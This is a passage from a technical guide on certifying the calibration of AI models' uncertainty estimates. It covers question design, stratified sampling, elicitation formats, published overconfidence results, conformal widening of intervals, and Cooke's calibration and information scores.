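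A certifier can also calculate new facts from existing data. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) does this with a US health survey, a set of job advertisements and a database of company funding. A program picks up to three conditions at random, keeps the records that meet them and calculates an average. One question asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The information needed for a sensible estimate is widely available, but probably nobody has published the answer.

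The method produced 178 questions using few resources. Nineteen concern averages over a whole data set, some of which are well known, and the other 159 concern subgroups. Renda and colleagues accept that some answers may still have leaked. Remembering them can't have helped much, though, since the models' estimates were only about as informative as five records drawn at random.

They kept a subgroup only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5%, and by more than the subgroup's own standard error. This removes questions for which the overall average would have been a good answer, so the remaining questions don't represent all subgroups. A certifier who wants a random sample should leave this filter out. The answers also contain some error because they come from limited samples. A more serious weakness is that the health survey is public, so a model that can run code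 could download the data and calculate the exact answer.

### Secret questions

Many tasks have no numerical answer that a certifier could calculate or wait to observe. To test whether a model finds the risky clauses in a contract, for example, the certifier needs contracts and an answer key, and must keep both private. Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets or freshly generated questions for testing agents that search the web.

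Writing new questions takes a lot of work. For *LiveBrowseComp*, professional annotators wrote 335 questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. Other annotators checked that each question had only one correct answer and that nobody could answer it from older sources. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search tools, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both tests.

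A question stops being secret once the certifier sends it to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer may keep a log. The certifier should therefore retire each question after use. Publishing the retired questions would let outsiders check old certificates. The replacements must be about as difficult, or a change in the score may reflect the questions rather than the model. Drawing old and new questions at random from the same pool makes large differences in difficulty unlikely.

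The choice between the four methods depends mostly on the task and the model's tools. Calculated statistics are the cheapest option for a model without tools. For a model that can search the web and run code, future outcomes and unpublished records are safer. Secret questions are often the only option for tasks such as reviewing contracts, but they don't help if the answer is a well-known fact, such as the population of Venice.

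### Drawing a random sample

In human studies, the analyst picks a small number of seed questions by hand. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane now suggest at least 15 for a study with up to 35 target questions. A set this small can be enough to compare experts, but the usual formulas for a certificate's margin of error assume that the questions were sampled at random, not picked by hand.

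Readily available questions can be very unrepresentative. In the breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce of ForecastBench, a well-known test of AI forecasting, 3,353 of the 6,402 questions concern security and defence, and 3,220 of those come from a single database of armed conflicts. Only 297 concern healthcare and biology. A model's average over all the questions would mostly measure how well it predicts conflict statistics.

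To draw a random sample, a certifier needs a sampling frame, which is a list of tasks to choose from. A log of real use is usually the best one available. The certifier can then divide the frame into groups of similar tasks, called strata, and draw at random from each. Without strata, a random sample of 40 questions has a 13% chance of containing none from a group that makes up 5% of use.

Suppose planners at several regional health departments use a model for numerical estimates, such as how many hospital beds their region will need next month. The certifier wants to check that the model's 90% intervals contain the true figure 90% of the time. The certifier defines the population as all questions in which a planner asks for a number describing their own region, now or within the next year. This definition excludes national figures and advice about individual patients, and the certifier should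 note that on the certificate.

The certifier reads 1,000 questions chosen at random from the departments' logs and sorts them into four strata. The shares in the log serve as the operational profile. If the certifier has decided on 400 test questions, they can divide them in proportion and set aside an equal number in reserve:

| Stratum | Share of use | Test questions | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
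| Hospital admissions and beds | 45% | 180 | 180 |
| Common infectious diseases | 30% | 120 | 120 |
| Vaccination | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Outbreaks of rare diseases | 5% | 20 | 20 |

Twenty questions are not many for rare outbreaks, where a bad estimate could do the most harm. The certifier might add another 20, but must then weight each stratum's score by its share of use so that the extra questions don't skew the overall result. Suppose the model's intervals contain the truth 90% of the time in the first three strata and 60% of the time for rare outbreaks. The plain average over the 420 questions is 87.1%, but the weighted average, which is the right figure for the planners, is 88.5%.

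Most of the logged questions have no known answer, so for each question in the sample, the certifier writes the closest version whose answer will soon become available. A question about beds next winter might become one about beds next month, with the same region, wording and answer format. The new question is a domain prediction, the kind that Hanea and Nane prefer. Next month is easier to forecast than next winter, so the certifier should also include some longer forecasts or limit the certificate to forecasts one month ahead. Many of the answers will also depend on the same flu season, so they provide less evidence than answers to the same number of unrelated questions.

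The reserve has to come from the same draw as the test questions. It provides replacements for questions that leak or turn out to be ambiguous, and a test for the model's next version. The certifier should decide whether to discard a question before seeing the model's answer, and replace it with one from the same stratum. For forecasting questions, which go out of date, the reserve would contain each question's region, quantity and format, with the date left blank. A further batch of perhaps 100 questions is for fitting any correction to the model's stated confidence, because fitting it to the test questions would inflate the score.

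### Questions without a checkable answer

Some of the planners' questions will have no checkable version. A planner might ask how many hospital admissions a vaccination campaign prevented, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. If 100 of the 400 questions are like this, replacing them with checkable ones is the easiest solution, but the score would then describe only three quarters of the domain.

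People who build AI tests routinely select questions in this way. *AutoSciBench* (2026), a system that generates tests for scientific agents, first checks whether a question leads to one exact answer. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a collection of 423 real-world problems, from which the team rejected any where success depended on unstructured expert judgment. *LiveBrowseComp* leaves out facts that may change within 90 days, such as a film's total earnings. These rules are sensible for a test that a computer can grade, but they exclude much of what people ask.

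In the humanities, test questions can leave out much of an expert's work. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) presents QuestBench, 256 questions in the humanities and social sciences that students wrote for a course. The correct answers average 29 characters, about the length of a book title. A historian may well ask a model for an answer that short, but much of a historian's work is weighing sources and building an argument, which takes more space.

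This selection probably makes models look more reliable than they are, because developers can most easily train them on tasks that a computer can grade. Selecting for difficulty has the opposite effect. All four of the main models tested failed on the same half of the QuestBench questions, and LiveBrowseComp dropped any question that at least one of three annotators could solve within 30 minutes. Both biases can occur in the same test, so a certifier can't assume that the score is too high or too low.

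The answer key can be wrong even for questions that look checkable. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions, many of them written by academics. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of the questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions raised the models' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. An error of that size could easily determine whether a model is certified, so the certifier should have the answer key checked before the test.

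The certifier can calculate how much the uncheckable questions might matter. Suppose the model's intervals contain the truth for 92% of the checkable questions, which make up 75% of the domain. If the intervals were wrong for all the other questions, the overall figure would be 0.75 × 92% = 69%. If they were right for all of them, it would be 94%. The certifier could therefore certify only 69% for the whole domain, even before allowing for sampling error.

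The certifier could narrow this range, at greater expense, by picking 30 of the 100 uncheckable questions at random and paying a panel of epidemiologists to estimate the answers from detailed records, without seeing the model's estimates. If the model's intervals contained the panel's figure for 21 of the 30, or 70%, the overall estimate would be 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 70% = 86.5%. The panel's figures are still opinions, so the certificate should show the 92% and the 70% separately. The certifier can also score the epidemiologists on a separate set of seed questions before relying on their answers.

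## Asking a model for its uncertainty, and correcting what it says

Once the certifier has the questions, they need the model's uncertainty in a format they can score. Human experts need training and a long interview to provide this, while a model can answer in almost any format immediately. But its answers depend on the format, the wording and the settings, and its intervals are usually much too narrow. The certifier therefore has to fix the procedure in advance, and may want to correct the intervals before anyone relies on them.

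### Four sources of uncertainty

The Classical Model scores quantiles, so the most direct method is to ask for them. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for a lower, a middle and an upper figure for each forecast, much as Cooke does with people. Other researchers ask for a best guess and a 95% interval. That is enough to measure coverage, but Cooke's calibration score also needs the median, which may differ from the best guess, and the split of the remaining 5% between the two ends, which the interval doesn't give. Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for their uncertainty in three forms: a distribution with its parameters, five quantiles, or a mean and a standard deviation. The form made little difference, so a certifier can use whichever suits the score.

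For multiple-choice questions, the certifier can ask the model for a probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the percentage chance that the letter was right. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess. This format gives a probability only for the chosen option, but a doctor comparing four diagnoses would want one for each, adding up to 100.

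A language model writes in small units of text, called tokens, and internally calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D can serve as the model's confidence in each answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's stated 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, compared with 85% for intervals built from its token probabilities. The researchers couldn't try this on the other companies' models because those companies didn't reveal enough of the probabilities.

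Step-by-step reasoning can also make token probabilities harder to interpret. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that it changes how reliable these probabilities are in models that handle images and text. One likely cause is that once a model has written an argument for option B, it will almost certainly write "B" next, however weak the argument was.

A certifier can combine token probabilities with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way, which averages over the first decimal digits the model might state, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 60% probability to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 7, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87, where 0.95 and 0.75 are the midpoints of the ranges that start with those digits. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation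 Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that this weighting separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated figure alone.

The last source is agreement across repeated answers. If a model gives the same answer in 16 of 20 attempts, its confidence is 80%. For a numerical question, the certifier can take quantiles of the repeated estimates. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many times the compute, and someone has to decide when two answers count as the same. A model can also make the same mistake every time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that averages the stated confidence over the attempts that gave the most common answer.

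Users often see a model's uncertainty only in words such as "probably". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested what such words mean for 13 models on 11 data sets, measuring confidence by agreement across repeated answers. They calculated GPT-5's average confidence for each phrase on one set of questions and used those averages to predict its confidence on other questions. The predictions were off by an average of 0.11 when both sets of questions came from the same data set and 0.26 when they came from different ones. A certificate based on numerical confidence therefore shows little about what "probably" means in the same model's ordinary answers.

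### What exactly is under test

A score applies only to the model version, prompt, reasoning setting and tools that were tested. Even small changes to the prompt can matter. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for intervals without giving a confidence level, the intervals covered 68% of the true values. When they asked for 90% intervals, coverage rose to 75%. This seven-point gain is larger than the gap between the three best models in their test. Asking for a higher confidence level doesn't always help, though. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals covered 64% of the answers, almost the same as its 90% intervals.

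A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that many common ways of measuring confidence are sensitive to rewording. The certifier should use the prompt users will have and try a few rewordings in a pilot.

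Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and the effect varies by model. In *QuantSightBench*, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. A certificate for a model at high effort may not hold for a customer who chooses low effort to save money.

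A model may answer the same question differently each time, even with every setting fixed. If users will see one answer, the certifier should score one answer per question, since averaging several would test a better forecaster than the one users get.

### Eleven models and 400 questions

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could replace human experts in estimating unknown quantities. It used nine models that reason before answering: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner. It ran these at low, medium and high effort where possible, and compared them with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, which don't reason at length.

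The researchers took 100 questions from each of four sources: a personality survey, the US health survey NHANES, a collection of national health statistics, and job data from Glassdoor. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models had to give an estimate and a 95% interval. As in *OpenEstimate*, the researchers calculated the answers from raw data to make them hard to recall.

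The models' 95% intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models without extended reasoning were about as overconfident as the others, so extended reasoning can't be the main cause.

Larger models were more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value at every effort level, compared with about 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra effort had no consistent benefit across the pooled reasoning models. It widened the intervals relative to the estimates but didn't significantly improve coverage. GPT-5.2 was one exception, as its median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high.

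To compare subjects, the researchers checked how often a model's estimate of a percentage was closer to the truth than a guess of 50%. This is an easy rival to beat:

| Source of questions | Estimates closer than a guess of 50% |
|---|---|
| Personality survey | 88.9% |
| National health statistics | 69.6% |
| Glassdoor | 65.7% |
| US health survey | 60.9% |

On the US health survey, the models tended to guess low. Their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Their low estimates were accurate for rare conditions but poor for common ones.

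In a small trial at low effort, with 25 questions from each source, web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but that comparison used only 32 questions and the difference could be due to chance. The paper says in one place that the trial covered six models and in another that it covered four, so the result is best treated as preliminary.

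Qin and Andriushchenko, by contrast, found that access to a news archive generally improved forecasts, especially for weaker models. The results may differ because the questions did. Recent news helps forecast a company's sales, but a search for an unpublished statistic may find only figures for a different group of people.

### When the model doesn't answer

Hobor and colleagues received many responses without three usable numbers. Most were refusals or requests for clarification. These gaps distort comparisons of accuracy:

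| Model and effort | Questions without a usable answer | Median error on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, low | 88.8% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, high | 0% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 0% | 20.9% |

Both models answered fewer questions at low effort, and those questions tended to be easier, which makes it look as if more effort reduces accuracy. DeepSeek-Reasoner often used up its allowance of 2,000 tokens on reasoning and returned nothing.

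Dropping the missing answers would reward a model for skipping hard questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead replaced each one with a random choice at 25% confidence, which gives an average Brier score of 0.1875. This rule can also reward refusals. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 in their test, so it would have done better by refusing every question.

Interval questions have no natural equivalent of a random guess that could stand in for a refusal. Counting each refusal as a miss is strict. A model that answers 80% of the questions, with intervals that contain the true value for 90% of those, would score 72%. Counting a refusal as a hit, as if the model had given an infinitely wide interval, is too generous. A model with 85% coverage could reach 90% by refusing a third of the questions.

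A better solution is to require, for example, that the model answer at least 95% of the questions and that its 90% intervals contain the truth for at least 90% of those it answers. When comparing two models, the certifier can also score them on the questions that both answered. Requests for clarification often mean that a question is badly worded, which a dry run should reveal before the real test.

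### Why other studies look more encouraging

Renda and colleagues used the same US health survey, along with job data from Glassdoor, but their results were less extreme. The models were overconfident about health and company funding, and underconfident about jobs. Better models can't explain the less extreme results, because the study tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3 and Qwen3, most of which are older than the models in the Hobor study.

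The prompts may explain part of the difference. Renda and colleagues told the models to reason first and to describe their uncertainty about the population figure. In an example question, Hobor and colleagues ask for a "95% confidence interval", a term statisticians also use for a survey's sampling error. A model might therefore have given the narrow margin of a large survey instead of its own uncertainty. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A certifier can avoid the ambiguity by asking for one figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below and another that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

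Other researchers have copied human procedures more closely. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, told models to act as experts and follow an interview protocol designed for people. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, simulated panels using the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise. They gave one model five different professional backgrounds and treated the five versions as separate experts. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

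To check the panels against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used published results from three cybersecurity tests. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates, and asked for the missing figure. This part of the study used a single round without revision. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Lorenz and Fritz call the estimates well calibrated, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points for these two models.

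That calibration error compares the average of similar estimates with the average true rate, so it doesn't measure whether the panelists knew how wrong they might be. Suppose a panel estimates 42% for one agent and 48% for another, and the true rates are 35% and 55%. Both averages are 45%, so the calibration error is zero, although each estimate is off by seven points. If the panel had given a range of five points on either side of each estimate, both ranges would have missed the true rate. The panelists' actual ranges contained the true value 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. The prompt asked for a plausible range without stating a probability, so there is no target to compare those percentages with.

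The panels also had much more help than the models in the Hobor study. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between estimates and true rates on one test, Cybench, fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A hospital that supplies last year's figures with each question might get similarly accurate estimates, but the certificate would then have to require the same supporting data whenever the model is used.

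Giving one model five backgrounds is also no substitute for consulting five experts. In a separate ransomware exercise, estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between backgrounds on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same background. After the panelists read the group summary, the difference between backgrounds shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Close agreement among backgrounds on one model is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is precise.

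The ransomware exercise also showed how much a question's wording can matter. The briefing listed an average ransom of $550,000 when victims paid and a 30% chance that they paid. Four of the five panelists on each model started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, while the human experts had estimated the ransom when victims paid. An automatic test would have scored the panelists' answers as bad judgment, but after Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every panelist's estimate for attackers with access to the least capable AI model was within 6% of $550,000.

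Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This is another reason to match the difficulty of the test to the domain.

### Tests of newer models

*ConfidenceBench* tests 15 models and settings, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, words at particular places in famous books, and facts almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 scored worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1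 Flash-Lite, was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had equal Brier scores, although Gemini answered 83% of the questions correctly and Claude answered 76%. On a separate measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, the volunteer did best with an error of 0.053, followed by Claude at 0.069 and Gemini at 0.086. A certifier who wants evidence about calibration should not rely on the Brier score alone.

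A model can be more accurate than a much smaller one but worse calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on the same 300 questions. Gemini was more accurate, but its calibration error was 0.248, compared with 0.125 for the smaller model.

One outcome can't show whether a single probability was right, because a company with a 12% risk of default either defaults or doesn't. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing simulated case files from rules that fix the exact probability. They gave 16 models examples with known outcomes and compared the models' stated probabilities with the exact ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on decisions about scientific papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on credit risk and on detecting hidden messages. A certifier could use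 such cases to choose between prompts, but good results on invented companies wouldn't justify certifying a model for real lending.

Intervals have remained a weak point. *CausalDS* (2026) tested twelve models that analyse data and estimate the effect of one thing on another, and found that interval calibration was every model's weakest area. Its results fit a pattern in earlier studies:

| Source | Models | Stated level | Actual coverage |
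|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Small OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| *CausalDS* | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |

These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks and levels differ. In *QuantSightBench*, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. In *CausalDS*, 72% of the intervals that missed were centred in about the right place but too narrow, so widening them would have fixed many of the misses.

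### Widening the intervals step by step

Conformal prediction is a method of working out how much to widen intervals, using questions whose answers are known. Engineers have other methods for stated probabilities, such as temperature and Platt scaling. Hobor and colleagues applied conformal prediction separately to each combination of model, effort level and data set. With 100 usable answers, the procedure is:

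1. Pick 30 questions at random for calibration and keep the other 70 for testing.
2. For each calibration question, divide the distance between the estimate and the true value by the width of the stated interval. The result is the error score.
3. Sort the 30 scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (30 + 1) × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. Call this score *q*.
4. For each test question, replace the interval with the estimate plus or minus *q* times the stated width.
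5. Count how many of the new intervals contain the true value.

Suppose a model estimates that 20% of a group smokes, with an interval from 18% to 22%, and the true figure is 27%. The estimate is off by 7 points and the interval is 4 points wide, so the error score is 7/4 = 1.75. If the largest of the 30 scores is 3, then *q* is 3. For a new question with an estimate of 40% and an interval from 37% to 43%, the corrected interval is 40 ± 3 × 6, or 22% to 58%.

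The largest of the 30 calibration scores sets the correction because the second-largest would be big enough less than 95% of the time. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its error score is equally likely to take any rank among the 31. It has a 1 in 31 chance of being the largest, so the largest calibration score is big enough with probability 30/31, or 96.8%. For the second-largest, the probability is 29/31, or 93.5%.

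With 18 calibration questions, the largest score is big enough only 18/19 of the time, or 94.7%, so this method cannot guarantee 95% coverage with any finite interval. Nineteen questions are just enough, giving exactly 95%.

| Calibration questions | Score that sets the 95% correction |
|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | None is large enough |
| 19 to 38 | Largest |
| 39 to 58 | Second-largest |
| 100 | Fifth-largest |

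Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions, which is too few for the level they use. With 15, the largest score supports a guarantee of only 15/16, or 93.75%. Refusals also reduce the number of questions available for calibration. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, which left an average of about 22 per data set.

When the largest score sets the correction, one unusual question can determine the width of every corrected interval. If 29 scores are no higher than 3 and the other is 12, all the corrected intervals become four times as wide as they would be with a *q* of 3. The certifier should check the answer key for that question, but shouldn't discard the question just because the model did badly on it.

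The correction brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations in the study, but it made the intervals much wider. Hobor and colleagues report that *q* was usually between 2 and 5 and describe this as a two- to fivefold expansion. By their formula, however, the new interval extends *q* times the original width on each side, so it is four to ten times as wide as the original. At a *q* of 5, the interval from 37% to 43% becomes 10% to 70%, which may well contain the true value but is too wide to help much with planning a clinic.

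The method also discards any asymmetry in the original interval. If a model estimates that 2% of people have a disease, with an interval from 1% to 6%, a *q* of 2 gives a new interval from −8% to 12%. The certifier can cut off the part below 0% without losing coverage.

Epstein and colleagues used a simpler version that moves both ends of the interval outward by the same amount for every question. This works when all the answers are in the same units, and theirs were all expressed as powers of ten. They calibrated on 500 questions (a 99% correction needs at least 99) and tested on another 500. The corrected 99% intervals reached about 99% coverage, and a score that penalizes both width and misses fell by more than half.

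### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds however poor the model's uncertainty estimates are, because worse estimates lead to wider intervals. It requires the calibration questions and the later questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any pattern of results. Random draws from the same pool meet this condition, but questions from another hospital, a new flu season or a different mix of users may not. The guarantee also no longer holds if the model, prompt, effort level or tools change, because the old error scores don't describe the new system.

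The promised 95% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the certifier might have drawn. A lucky set, with no large errors, gives intervals that are too narrow. With 30 independent questions, true coverage falls below 95% if all 30 error scores fall within the lowest 95% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.95^30, or about 21%. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured this kind of variation on multiple-choice questions, where the method produces a set of options instead of an interval. With a target of 90%, coverage from a single random split ranged from about 86% to 94%. One of the models, Jais, needed sets of more than three options on average to reach the target, so its sets ruled out very little.

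The guarantee also applies only to the domain as a whole, so the regional health planners' intervals could meet it and still miss often on questions about rare outbreaks. A certifier who wants a guarantee for rare outbreaks needs a separate calibration set of those questions.

The planners' certifier set aside about 100 questions for fitting corrections. With 100 scores, the correction for 90% intervals uses the 91st score from smallest to largest, because 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. The certifier then tests the corrected intervals on the other 400 questions and states on the certificate whether the claim covers the raw or the corrected output.

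Conformal prediction, as Hobor and colleagues used it, produces only the two ends of an interval, but the Classical Model also needs a median. The certifier can ask the model for all three quantiles and correct each separately. For the 95% quantile, the error score would be the true value minus the model's median, divided by the model's 95% quantile minus its median. The 5% quantile works the same way, with distances measured downward from the median. Each of these corrections also needs at least 19 questions.

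## Computing the calibration and information scores

Once the true answers are known, the certifier can score the model's three quantiles against them. The Classical Model's formulas for the calibration and information scores are the same for any kind of expert. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, writes that the expert could be a person, a computer code or a combination of the two.

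### The calibration score

The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins, whose probabilities, p₁ to p₄, are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. A true answer equal to one of the quantiles counts towards the bin below it. The analyst counts the true answers in each bin and divides by the number of questions, N, to get the observed shares, s₁ to s₄. The test statistic is

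T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over the four bins. An empty bin adds nothing. T is zero when the observed shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart.

The calibration score is the probability that a model with correct probabilities would get a T at least this large by chance. If the questions are independent and there are enough of them, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares add up to one and any three determine the fourth. In a spreadsheet, the formula CHISQ.DIST.RT(T, 3) gives the score.

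Suppose three imaginary models each answer 20 questions about percentages, such as the share of older people in a region who have had a flu vaccine:

| Model | True answers in each bin | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 |
| C | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |

For A, the last two bins match their expected shares of 45% and 5%, so they add nothing to T. The first bin has 10% of the true answers instead of 5%, and the second has 40% instead of 45%. T is therefore 40 × (0.10 × ln 2 + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.45)) = 0.89. B is overconfident. Twelve of the 20 true answers fell outside its 90% intervals, when about two should have. For C, the share of true answers in each bin exactly matched the expected share.

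Low scores are common among human experts. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts from older studies, and 73% were below 0.05. They also warn against reading much into the difference between two good scores. In their example, two experts give identical answers to ten questions except for four of the medians. The expert whose four medians are exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. An exact hit counts towards the second bin, so the lower-scoring expert has six answers in that bin and only two in the third.

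This quirk could matter more for AI models, which have sometimes memorized an exact figure. A model whose median was exactly right on all 20 questions would have every answer in the second bin. Its calibration score would be about 0.0000005, lower than B's. If the certifier instead assigned exact hits alternately to the two middle bins, the same model would score 0.24. But 20 exact hits would probably mean the questions had leaked.

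The chi-square distribution is also a rough approximation when there are few questions. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) note in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* that with ten questions, perfectly calibrated experts score 0.40 on average instead of 0.50. A certifier can avoid the approximation by simulation. A computer assigns 20 answers to the four bins at random, with the correct probabilities, calculates T, and repeats this 100,000 times. The model's score is the share of repetitions in which T is at least as large as the model's own T.

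The score also ignores where in a bin the true value falls. A true value just above the model's high figure counts the same as one a thousand times larger. Rongen and colleagues compared Cooke's score with four alternatives that do use the position. Of 530 experts, 27% scored above 0.05 on Cooke's measure, compared with 58% on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and 62% on the Cramér–von Mises test. Those two tests are less sensitive to true values in the outer bins, so they penalize overconfidence less. All four alternatives also require an assumption about the shape of the expert's distribution between the stated quantiles. On one, the Anderson–Darling test, the share of experts above 0.05 fell from 46% to 17% when the researchers assumed a different shape. Because overconfidence is the usual fault in language models' intervals, Cooke's simple count is probably the better choice for a certifier,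 who can list the largest misses separately.

### The information score

The information score measures how much a model's distribution differs from a flat one, in which every value in some range is equally likely. The analyst therefore needs a range for each question. The usual rule takes the lowest (L) and highest (U) values among all the panel members' quantiles and the true answer, and adds 10% of the distance between them at each end:

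L* = L − 0.1 × (U − L)
U* = U + 0.1 × (U − L)

For percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100.

The next step is to express the width of each of the model's four bins as a share of the whole range, r₁ to r₄. The information in the answer to one question is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the model's information score is the average over all the questions. The formula assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly within each bin. If the panel's answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise measuring the widths on a logarithmic scale.

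Here is one question with a range from 0 to 100:

| Model | Stated quantiles | Shares of the range | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 70 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.39 |
| B | 38, 40, 42 | 0.38, 0.02, 0.02, 0.58 | 2.58 |
| C | 5, 50, 95 | 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 0 |

B puts 90% of its probability on 4% of the range, so its answer is very informative if it is right. C's quantiles match those of the flat distribution, so its answer contains no information. In the older studies, experts' information scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, and half were above 1.47.

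A high information score doesn't always mean a narrow interval. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who states 40, 50 and 60 with one who states 15, 17 and 75. The second interval is three times as wide, but both answers score about 1.15 because the second expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. A planner who looks only at the ends of the interval would find the first answer much more useful. The certificate should therefore also give the typical width of the intervals.

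### Multiplying the scores

Suppose the answers in the last table are typical of the three models, so each model's average information score is the one shown.

| Model | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.0000014 | 2.58 | 0.0000035 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B's information score is nearly seven times A's, but A's calibration score is about 600,000 times B's. Cooke designed the product of the two scores so that calibration outweighs information. Cooke and Goossens call calibration a "fast" function and information a "slow" one. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

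B can't catch up with A by narrowing its intervals. Halving the width of its two middle bins would add only about 0.9 × ln 2, or 0.62, to its information score. B would have to halve them about 380,000 times, even if the narrower intervals caused no further misses.

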